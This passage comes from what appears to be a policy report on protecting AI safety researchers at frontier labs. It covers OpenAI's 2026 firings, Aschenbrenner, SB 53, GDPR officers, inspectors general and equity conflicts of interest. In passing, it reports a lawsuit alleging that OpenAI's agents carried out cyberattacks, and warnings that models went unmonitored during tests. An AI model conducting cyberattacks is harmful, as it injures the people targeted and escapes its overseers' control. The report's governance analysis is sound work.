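The timing fits either account. An inquiry in September explains why the dismissals came when they did, whereas Korbak had been raising concerns for months. But the three had been arguing inside the company about the secret that leaked, and people who argue about a secret will be among the first suspects when it gets out. A leak inquiry conducted in good faith can therefore still affect safety staff most. Balesni seems to allow for this possibility. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety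 researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him wished it had been just a badly executed investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

The effect on colleagues does not depend on the motive. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues now fear talking to third parties or raising safety concerns. He has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible, because staff who can't tell what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same.

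#### The part of the oversight bodies

The SSC would have been a natural body to examine the evidence before the dismissals, but its members received a letter a week afterwards. Nothing public shows that they approved the decision, reviewed it or knew about it in advance. OpenAI's reply came from its research leaders, and Korbak says he heard the news in a meeting with the head of safety. The SSC can halt a release, but its published powers do not cover personnel. The SAG would not have been an independent check, since it consists of company leaders appointed by other leaders. None of the three bodies had replied publicly by early December.

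If Balesni's account is right, at least one director knew about the work that later made him a suspect. That director could have told the investigators how senior people had viewed the work, though there is no public evidence that anyone asked.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to preserve readable reasoning, to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and to protect open discussion, partly by setting out how employees may work with outside organisations. They do not propose changing who may dismiss safety staff. With clear rules on working with outside organisations, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and OpenAI would have had a specific breach to point to.

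#### What happened next

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no answer was public by early December. Casar's office had already published his complaint that OpenAI was unwilling to provide information he had requested about its security incidents.

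The letter's signatories also cite a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This episode resembles the opening case, except that the danger turned out to be real.

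So far the Democrats have only been able to ask for information. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which gives it the power to subpoena. A committee could then subpoena the records of OpenAI's inquiry.

The three had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised.

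### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company accused him of leaking. According to the Free Press Journal, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said that he had checked the document for sensitive material and that colleagues often sought outside feedback this way. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

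He also said that he had earlier written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that he sent it to some of the directors after a serious security incident. By his account, the personnel department gave him a warning for this. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, it told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

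An OpenAI spokesperson told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised had not led to his departure. The spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns but disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner's account is that he was fired for doing what a direct reporting line is supposed to let an employee do, while OpenAI's is that he was fired for breaking a confidentiality rule, not for his critical memo. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the same is true of the 2026 case. Two cases are too few to show a policy, but in both, the company that made the accusation also ruled on it, and no independent person has published a view of the evidence.

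### California's SB 53

Employees were among the first to ask for protection. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes an open letter in which current and former OpenAI staff asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns, internally and in public, without fear of retaliation. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI about its whistleblower rules to judge whether the federal government needed to step in (request published in The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record*, 2024). California acted before Congress, and its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

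SB 53 adds protections only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher in the opening case would qualify, but a product engineer who notices that somebody has switched off a filter might not, and contractors are not covered.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the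 problem.

That list of recipients does not mention directors, though a director probably counts as a person with authority over an employee. It also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, so in the 2026 dispute, Korbak's messages to METR would give him little protection under SB 53 if he sued. He would have to rely on the concerns he raised inside OpenAI about models whose reasoning people can't follow, and persuade a court that those concerns described a danger as large as the law requires.

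Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This gives safety researchers a legal route to the board, but it is too slow for the opening case, because quarterly sharing would probably miss the two weeks before launch. Anonymity also offers little protection if only three people ran the test.

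The remedies help with the problem of proof. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make a losing company pay her legal fees. In a case like Korbak's, OpenAI would have to show the court what he shared, rather than rely on a general statement about trust, and show that it would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for sharing the same thing.

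California's attorney general has been more interested in evidence from safety staff since November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company puts growth before safety and has refused to give his office detailed information about its incidents. The claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on the treatment of employees. But a safety researcher with relevant evidence could now take it to an office that wants it, and she would have more legal protection than if she sent the same evidence to METR.

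### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a broader proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
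| Subject of the report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that could let foreigners obtain AI technology |
| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can investigate |
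| Main remedies | Temporary court orders, legal fees, a heavier burden of proof on the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

The clause on security gaps would probably have covered Aschenbrenner's memo. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make staff give up these rights. But like SB 53, it does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would not have settled whether Korbak could write to Greenblatt on Signal.

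A different federal bill could weaken California's SB 53. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft that he says Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Without those duties, employees would have fewer breaches to report, even if Congress kept the law's protection against retaliation.

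### Data protection officers in the European Union

SB 53 lets an employee go to court after a dismissal, while European law tries to prevent one kind of dismissal from happening. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive personal data on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer, who advises the organisation and monitors whether it obeys the law. The officer is often an employee, and so may have to tell their own employer that a profitable use of data is illegal.

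Article 38(3) of the GDPR gives a data protection officer three protections. Nobody may instruct her on how to do her work, she reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise her for performing her tasks. The words "for performing" weaken the last protection, because an employer who wants to dismiss her can give another reason. She then has to prove the real one, much like an at-will employee in California.

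Germany closes this gap by requiring companies to have just cause to dismiss a data protection officer they were obliged to appoint, whatever reason they give. Her employment remains protected for a year after she leaves the post. Two companies asked the courts whether EU law permits such a strict rule.

In *Leistritz*, a company dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, about six months after appointing her. It said it was restructuring and would outsource legal advice and data protection. German courts held that this was not just cause. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that member states may go further than the GDPR by requiring just cause for dismissal, as long as they do not prevent a company from dismissing an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job.

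*X-FAB*, decided in February 2023, concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him from the data protection post, arguing that the two roles conflicted. The Court of Justice again accepted the German just cause rule. It added that a conflict exists if an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because he would then be checking his own decisions. Germany's Federal Labour Court concluded a few months later that the company had been entitled to remove him.

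Under the German rule, an executive at an AI company could not get rid of a troublesome assurance team by announcing a reorganisation. That is a realistic risk, given how often OpenAI reorganises its safety teams. *X-FAB* also shows that a person with strict protection can still be removed. But both rulings concern one officer per organisation, whose duties the law defines. An AI company may employ dozens of safety researchers, and many of them also build the safeguards that others assess.

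The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported in January 2024 that most of the officers surveyed received no instructions on how to do their work. It also reported that some, despite their job protection, had too few resources or did not report to top management. The GDPR also lets a company hire an outside officer on a service contract, so an employer who dislikes the employment rule can avoid creating the job. An AI company might also try to limit the effect of strong protection, by keeping its assurance team very small.

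### Inspectors general in the US government

Inspectors general audit and investigate US federal agencies from the inside. They have more power than AI safety staff, and American law protects them mainly by making their dismissal public. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they report to both the agency head and Congress. At the large departments, the president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and only the president can remove them, so the officials they investigate cannot.

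The president can remove an inspector general without a particular ground, but must give both houses of Congress his reasons in writing 30 days in advance. This notice gave little protection in April 2020, when President Trump told Congress that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general. Trump put him on leave at once, so Atkinson did no work during the notice period. Under a 2022 amendment, the president must give detailed, case-specific reasons, and can put an inspector general on leave during the 30 days only if he finds that their presence poses a threat.

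On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of the inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the president had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them because he could give Congress notice and remove them again 30 days later.

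The government then put pressure on the inspectors general in other ways. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports their work, and released part of it only after Republican senators objected. Trump also nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's new inspector general. The choice gives some support to the worry that whoever can remove a watchdog will also look for a friendlier one, though a nominee with party ties may still do the job honestly.

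For AI companies, the main lesson is that a duty to give notice of a removal is weak protection without a remedy. If a boss does not fear the reaction of the people he has to notify, and a court will not undo the removal, he loses little by ignoring the duty. The rule did work less visibly for decades, since most presidents kept most inspectors general, including those their predecessors had appointed. It is hard to know how much of that came from the law and how much from custom.

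### Removal protection for AI safety staff

An AI company could adopt any of these protections by contract or in its committee's charter, without new legislation. The table applies four of them to the dismissals of October 2026.

| Protection | What OpenAI would have had to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Committee consent | Show the SSC its evidence and get its agreement first | Directors may approve whatever the security team shows them |
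| Dismissal only for cause | Prove a listed ground, such as leaking, to an arbitrator or court | Slow, and the employee may be out of work while she waits |
| Notice with written reasons | Tell each researcher and the SSC what he or she had done wrong, some weeks ahead | The company can give its reasons and go ahead |
| Fixed terms | Wait for the term to end, unless it had cause | Not renewing the term needs no reason |

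Requiring the committee's consent to dismissals does most to protect the reporting line, because it gives the final say to the people who receive the findings. Under this rule, the SSC would also have learned what OpenAI's investigators found, which it may still not know. But part-time directors don't have time to review every departure from a large safety organisation, and they shouldn't have to approve the dismissal of someone who never turns up to work. The requirement could therefore cover only the head of safety, the assurance team, and anyone who has sent the committee a finding in the past 12 months.

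How well a for-cause rule protects safety staff depends on who judges the cause. In both OpenAI disputes, the company gave a reason that any list of valid grounds would include, so the rule would have shifted the argument from whether leaking justifies dismissal to whether anyone had leaked. That would still be an improvement, because an outsider would have to examine the evidence.

Notice with written reasons is the easiest protection to provide and could cover all safety staff. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. A written accusation would have let him answer it and let a director compare the accusation with his answer. The experience of inspectors general suggests that failure to give proper notice should have a consequence. For example, the contract could provide that a dismissal does not take effect, and the company must keep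 paying the employee, until the company gives proper notice.

Fixed terms suit a head of assurance better than a researcher. A four-year term would outlast the anger over any one release, whereas the SAG's one-year terms offer hardly any protection. The committee would have to decide on renewal, because otherwise the chief executive could remove the head of assurance by waiting for the term to end and not renewing it.

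The best combination is probably to require written reasons for dismissing any member of the safety staff, and the committee's consent for dismissing anyone in the smaller group. Like the German rule, this would protect people from being dismissed for reasons that only sound neutral, such as a reorganisation, but it would not require a company to keep dozens of researchers for life.

### The need to dismiss people who leak

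A company that could not dismiss leakers would also be dangerous. If somebody copies the files that make up a powerful model, nobody can get them back. Knowledge of a model's design is also valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Even companies that favour outside scrutiny guard against leaks. The Wall Street Journal reports that when Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access close to that of its own employees, it told those employees not to share model architectures with METR because of the high risk of leaks.

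Employees could also abuse the protection. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work, or who knows that investigators are looking at her messages, could send the committee a safety finding and then claim that her dismissal was retaliation.

Both problems are easier to handle if the company separates access from employment. It can take a suspect's badge and close her accounts within the hour, which removes most of the danger, then give the committee or its adviser two weeks to review the evidence before her job ends. Even for the head of preparedness, two weeks of the base salary OpenAI advertised is only about $21,000. The law on inspectors general is similar: the president may send one home immediately if the person's presence poses a threat, but must still give Congress his reasons.

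The reviewer would need to see what information left the company, which rule forbade it, whether a manager had allowed it, and what the company did to others who had done the same. She would not need to decide whether the employee's safety finding was correct. Sending a finding to the committee the day before her dismissal would not protect an employee if the records showed that she had leaked a design. The committee could stop the dismissal if the records showed that her managers had approved the contact.

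A suspension still does harm. Colleagues will notice it, and the researcher can't run tests while it lasts, so an executive could suspend her to prevent testing in the two weeks before a launch. The company should notify the committee of any suspension on the same day and include the researcher's unfinished findings. It should also let her equity keep vesting during the suspension, since many employees fear losing unvested shares more than losing a salary.

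## How equity gives safety staff a stake in the decisions they judge

Employees may fear losing shares more than losing a salary because the shares can be worth far more. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than it would have cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company had about 5,300 employees three months later. Early staff probably hold much of that sum, but a safety researcher with a small part of it could still gain or lose a lot of money depending on what she reports.

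### From grant to cash

An AI company usually grants equity when it hires someone and may grant more later. A stock option lets the employee buy a share at a fixed exercise price, whatever the share is worth at the time. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share at no cost. Anthropic uses both. Its outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89, and investors paid $83 a share when the company listed in November (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). At that price, the average option was worth about $80.

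Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and the rest of a grant normally vests in steps. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options after joining in April 2024, and about 8.17 million were still unvested at the end of 2025, according to a Financial Express report on the share filing. That is the number an even four-year schedule would leave unvested after 20 months.

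Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so by September 2026 at least four in five of its employees had been there for less than two years. If their grants vest at Rao's pace, most of them have earned less than half of their equity.

Some of Rao's RSUs also depended on the company's listing. The same condition probably applied to many other employees' RSUs, because Anthropic would have had to record $2.9 billion of RSU expense if it had listed on 30 June. Until November, a safety finding serious enough to delay the listing could therefore have delayed their shares too.

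Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no open market. Companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which a buyer offers staff a set price for a limited number of shares. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with two years' service, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a later offer in April 2026, shareholders sold about $4.7 billion of stock at $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold then to depend less on the company received less than a third of the November price.

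After a listing, existing holders are often bound by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period so that they don't flood the market. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a lock-up that lifts in stages. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their covered holdings on the first day, and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell everything. The founders must wait up to a year, though they may sell up to 29% earlier. Because the dates depend partly on financial results, staff who plan to sell have a particular reason to dislike bad news just before a sale date.

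OpenAI's terms are harder to establish. Its current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. That December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait before new hires start earning equity. A new researcher there therefore starts earning it sooner than one at Anthropic.

### What a warning can cost

Suppose the researcher in the opening case has $2 million of vested and $3 million of unvested equity. All figures are illustrative. She expects the launch to slip and the company's value to fall by 2% if the directors act on her finding. She also thinks sending the finding raises her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points.

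The delay would cut the value of her $5 million in equity by 2%, or $100,000. If she were dismissed, she would keep her vested equity but lose the $3 million that is unvested, so the added 5% risk of dismissal costs her an expected $150,000. Her total expected loss is about $250,000, nearly half the base salary that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness.

In general, with vested equity V, unvested equity U, a fractional fall in value d and an added chance of dismissal p, the expected loss is d(V + U) + pU − dpU. The last term, which is only $3,000 here, avoids double-counting the fall in value of unvested equity that she would forfeit if dismissed.

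The first of these conflicts of interest affects everyone who owns shares, including the executive who wants to launch, and reporting anonymously does not remove it. The second affects only the researcher, and only if someone connects the finding with her.

A 2% fall is probably too high an estimate for a two-week delay. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion and that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at its listing price. Losing all its revenue for two weeks would cost the company about $2.6 billion, or 0.2% of its value, and would cost the researcher about $12,000. The shares would fall further only if investors took the delay as a sign of something worse, such as a rival pulling ahead. For a short delay, the risk of dismissal is therefore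 likely to be a bigger conflict of interest than equity.

For senior people the proportions are reversed. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He kept about 239.5 million shares after the listing, according to Financial Express, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 each. Options and RSUs made up only about 1% of his holding, so he would lose little equity if the company dismissed him. But a 2% fall in the share price would cost him about $400 million. Nothing suggests that this has affected his work, but an auditor would still say that he lacks independence in appearance and should not certify a release.

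Listing also makes the first conflict harder to ignore, because staff can now watch the share price all day. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which would have taken $425,000 off a $5 million holding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on listing day the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and "not bend to either business or political pressure". Staff who believe him have less reason to fear dismissal over a delay, but his promise doesn't change how much money the delay costs them.

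### Remedies for each cost

The table shows several remedies applied to the researcher's $5 million, ignoring the overlap. One assumption is that requiring a board committee's consent to dismiss her would cut the added risk from 5% to 1%.

| Remedy | Cost of the delay | Cost of the added dismissal risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| She sells her vested shares in advance | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
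| Cash of the same value, paid on the same schedule | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Committee must consent to dismissal | $100,000 | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| Equity keeps vesting after dismissal | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Cash that she keeps after dismissal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Selling shares achieves the least, and the researcher can't do it when she most needs to, after she learns of a danger that could move the share price. US insider trading law forbids her to sell until the public knows about it, unless she set up a trading plan before making the finding. The lock-up would also have to allow the sale.

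Paying a safety employee in cash instead of equity removes her stake in the share price. But if the cash is a bonus that she forfeits on leaving, she has as much to lose from dismissal as before.

Continued vesting would cost the company nothing extra unless it dismissed her. Anthropic already offers something similar to Rao, whose contract gives him additional vesting if the company dismisses him without cause. A researcher's contract could include the same clause. Somebody other than management would have to decide whether a dismissal was for cause, or the company could cancel the protection by alleging misconduct.

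### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI's documents allowed the company to take back vested equity, which employees are supposed to be able to keep. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in two articles for Vox that month. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

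Piper's second article used leaked documents to show how this could work. One clause let OpenAI reduce a former employee's holding to zero. The company could also exclude people from tender offers, which would have left them with shares they couldn't sell. Some had only seven days to decide.

Under such terms, the researcher could also lose her $2 million of vested equity, so she would have a reason to stay quiet even after leaving the company. Directors investigating why a launch went wrong might find that the people who knew most were afraid to talk.

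Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He later wrote that the equity he expected to lose by refusing made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman responded to the first article by writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision a mistake and said he was embarrassed by it and hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents from April 2023 that contained such provisions, although a signature does not prove that he had read them closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the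 ban on criticism, unless the ban bound OpenAI too. The promise covered Kokotajlo, so he kept his equity.

Altman may well be right that OpenAI never used the clause, but the company had no need to use it against people who signed and stayed silent.

### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) first reported that he had given up his equity by leaving. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Mills that he had left before any of it vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. His first vesting date would have been two months later.

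According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Coxon trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and moved to safety research only a week before he left. He accused both companies of racing towards AI systems that improve themselves and "gambling with our lives".

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he might gain from damage to Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and suggested that a pause in improving models might be necessary, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

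Coxon's case is weaker evidence of suppressed findings than the headlines imply. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He would also have received only the first part of his grant by waiting until November, so leaving early probably cost him less than it would have cost a colleague with years of equity about to vest.

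Some people who kept their jobs also spoke out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's concerns. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, unless regulation gets stronger or companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. If they hold equity, as most staff do, it didn't stop them from warning about AI in general. Reporting a finding that delays a particular launch is a harder test, because the executive responsible for the launch knows who delayed it.

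### Arguments for paying safety staff in equity

A company that offered safety staff no equity would find it harder to hire them, because many people who can test a large model could instead get a job building one, which comes with shares. Low pay might also lower the standing of safety staff. In Ellul and Yerramilli's study, banks that gave their risk officers high rank and pay tended to have less tail risk.

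But this is an argument for paying them well, and a rich company can do that in cash. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026. Giving each member of a 20-person assurance team $5 million would use less than 0.1% of it. Paying the same to everyone who works on safety would be much more expensive, which is another reason to keep the assurance team small.

Equity can also give employees the means to leave. A researcher who has sold $2 million of shares can afford to resign, or to send the directors a finding that may get her dismissed. The Free Press Journal notes that other researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, typically did so after years in the job, when their equity had already vested. This is consistent with equity helping them to leave, but unvested equity may also have kept them in their jobs longer. Equity gives an employee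 this freedom only if she can sell it, and savings from a high salary would do the same.

One argument is that equity rewards caution, because a disaster could ruin the company and shareholders therefore have a reason to prevent one. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports Anthropic's warning that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. In that case, the shareholders would bear them.

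This works when the harm also hurts the company, but much less well when it falls mainly on outsiders. California's law counts an incident that destroys more than $1 billion of property as catastrophic. If Anthropic caused $1 billion of damage and paid for all of it, it would lose about 0.09% of its value at the listing price, and the researcher's $5 million would shrink by about $4,500. The delay in the example costs her $100,000. She would gain financially from the delay only if it prevented more than $22 billion of damage, even if she were certain that the damage would otherwise happen and that the company would pay for it in full.

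If a model causes harm, the company's market value might fall by more than the damages it pays. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes that hurt hardly anyone, and a government might ban a model that had killed people. But investors can punish a company only for harm that someone traces to its model, which could be difficult if the model had helped a stranger plan an attack.

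Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so an incident that kills a million people costs them no more than one that only bankrupts the company. thezvi jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its stock and its bonds will perform identically. Equity therefore gives safety staff a good reason to prevent embarrassing failures but hardly any extra reason to prevent the worst ones.

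### Pledges to give equity away

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme to donate their equity. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock.

A researcher who gives her shares away will not get richer if a launch is on time. But if she cares about the charity, a company match can make the first conflict worse. Suppose she pledges $1 million of shares and the company adds another $3 million. A 2% fall in the share price then costs the charity $80,000, whereas she would have lost $20,000 by keeping her shares. She may also find it easier to excuse a risky launch when the money buys malaria nets than when it goes to her.

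Donating shares does little about the second conflict. A researcher can give vested shares to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts until the donor recommends charities, but she would have kept those shares even if she were dismissed. If she has promised to donate unvested shares and is dismissed, both she and the charity lose them.

A pledge changes even less if the donor can withdraw it. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If Olah honoured his in full, he would still keep shares worth about $4 billion at the listing price, and a 2% fall in the share price would cost him $80 million.

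Donors can also keep some of the voting power that comes with shares. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, and employees receive Class E votes largely in proportion to what they pledge.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). This addresses private gain, but the nonprofit still benefits when the share price rises. An assurance team would need a stricter arrangement, in which its members hold no shares and have no say over where any donated shares go.

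### What the overseers own

The people who receive a safety finding may also own equity. At Anthropic, members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee. But the trust acts through the directors it elects, who can own shares.

| Overseer | Role | Reported financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT trustees | Elect a majority of Anthropic's directors | No stake in the company; fixed fee for the chair |
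| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the listing price |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | A proposed purchase of $3 million of shares |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic's lead independent director | 9,410 RSUs; a donor-advised fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million of shares |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Former employee; any equity he kept is not publicly reported |

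Narasimhan bought most of his shares, through a company he and his wife own, rather than receiving them as pay. They cost about $10 million, Financial Express reports. A 2% fall in their value would cost him about $290,000, more than the researcher in the example would lose from both conflicts together. That sum may matter less to him, as chief executive of Novartis, than to her, and he has hardly any unvested equity for management to threaten. Still, he has a substantial financial interest in the company, while the trust that chose him avoids such interests.

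Anthropic's policy for outside directors will add to these holdings. From 2027, each director will receive $325,000 of stock a year and $100,000 in cash, with extra cash for chairing a committee. Companies pay directors in stock so that they will think like shareholders. This is sensible for most of a board's work, but odd for a safety committee, whose members may have to delay a launch that shareholders want.

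OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, but this rule doesn't require them to give up any shares they own. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity in the company and that Altman held none directly, but the board and the company's structure have changed since then.

Former employees often keep vested equity, but Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* describes Christiano's appointment without mentioning whether he kept any. Christiano has warned that the industry is not on track, so it is hard to suspect him of protecting a share price, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what equity each member of its Safety and Security Committee owns. Anthropic could give Narasimhan and Liddell cash instead of their annual stock awards, at a cost of $650,000 a year.

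## What other professions do about shares and bonuses

An accountant who audits Anthropic's books is not allowed to own any of its shares. Other professions have looser rules. Banks may pay bonuses, within limits, to staff who control risk, and internal auditors commonly earn more when their employer does well.

| Who does the checking | Shares in the company | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| External auditors | Forbidden to the audit firm, the people responsible for the audit and their immediate families | No fee may depend on the result of the audit |
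| Bank control staff | Generally allowed | Allowed, but not if they depend on the units the staff check |
| Internal auditors | Generally allowed | Common, and often dependent on company profit |

### The share ban for external auditors

The ban is in Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. An auditor is not independent if the firm, any "covered person" in it, or that person's spouse or dependants has a direct investment in the client, such as shares, bonds or options. No holding is small enough to be exempt. Four groups count as covered persons:

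- everyone on the audit team, including colleagues who advise it on technical questions
- the chain of command, meaning everyone who supervises the audit (up to the firm's chief executive), checks its quality, or helps to decide the lead partner's pay
- partners and managers who do at least 10 hours of other work for the client
- all other partners in the lead partner's office

The rules allow exceptions. An auditor who inherits shares in a client has up to 30 days to sell them, and she may own a small part of a diversified fund that invests in the client. Before a firm signs a contract with a new client or starts work, its people must sell their shares in that client. If somebody breaks the rule unknowingly, the firm still counts as independent as long as it corrects the problem promptly and has good controls. The largest firms need an automated system that tracks the investments of partners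 and managers.

The ban protects independence in appearance. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) explains that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will have less confidence in the accounts. Even an honest auditor with $500 of shares in a client causes that doubt.

The chain of command would be the most awkward part for an AI company to copy. If its assurance team reported to the chief executive, he would have to sell his shares. If the team reported to a board committee, its members, such as Vas Narasimhan at Anthropic, would have to sell theirs. A share ban that covered only the researchers would exempt the people who decide what to do with their findings.

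#### Rotation and cooling-off

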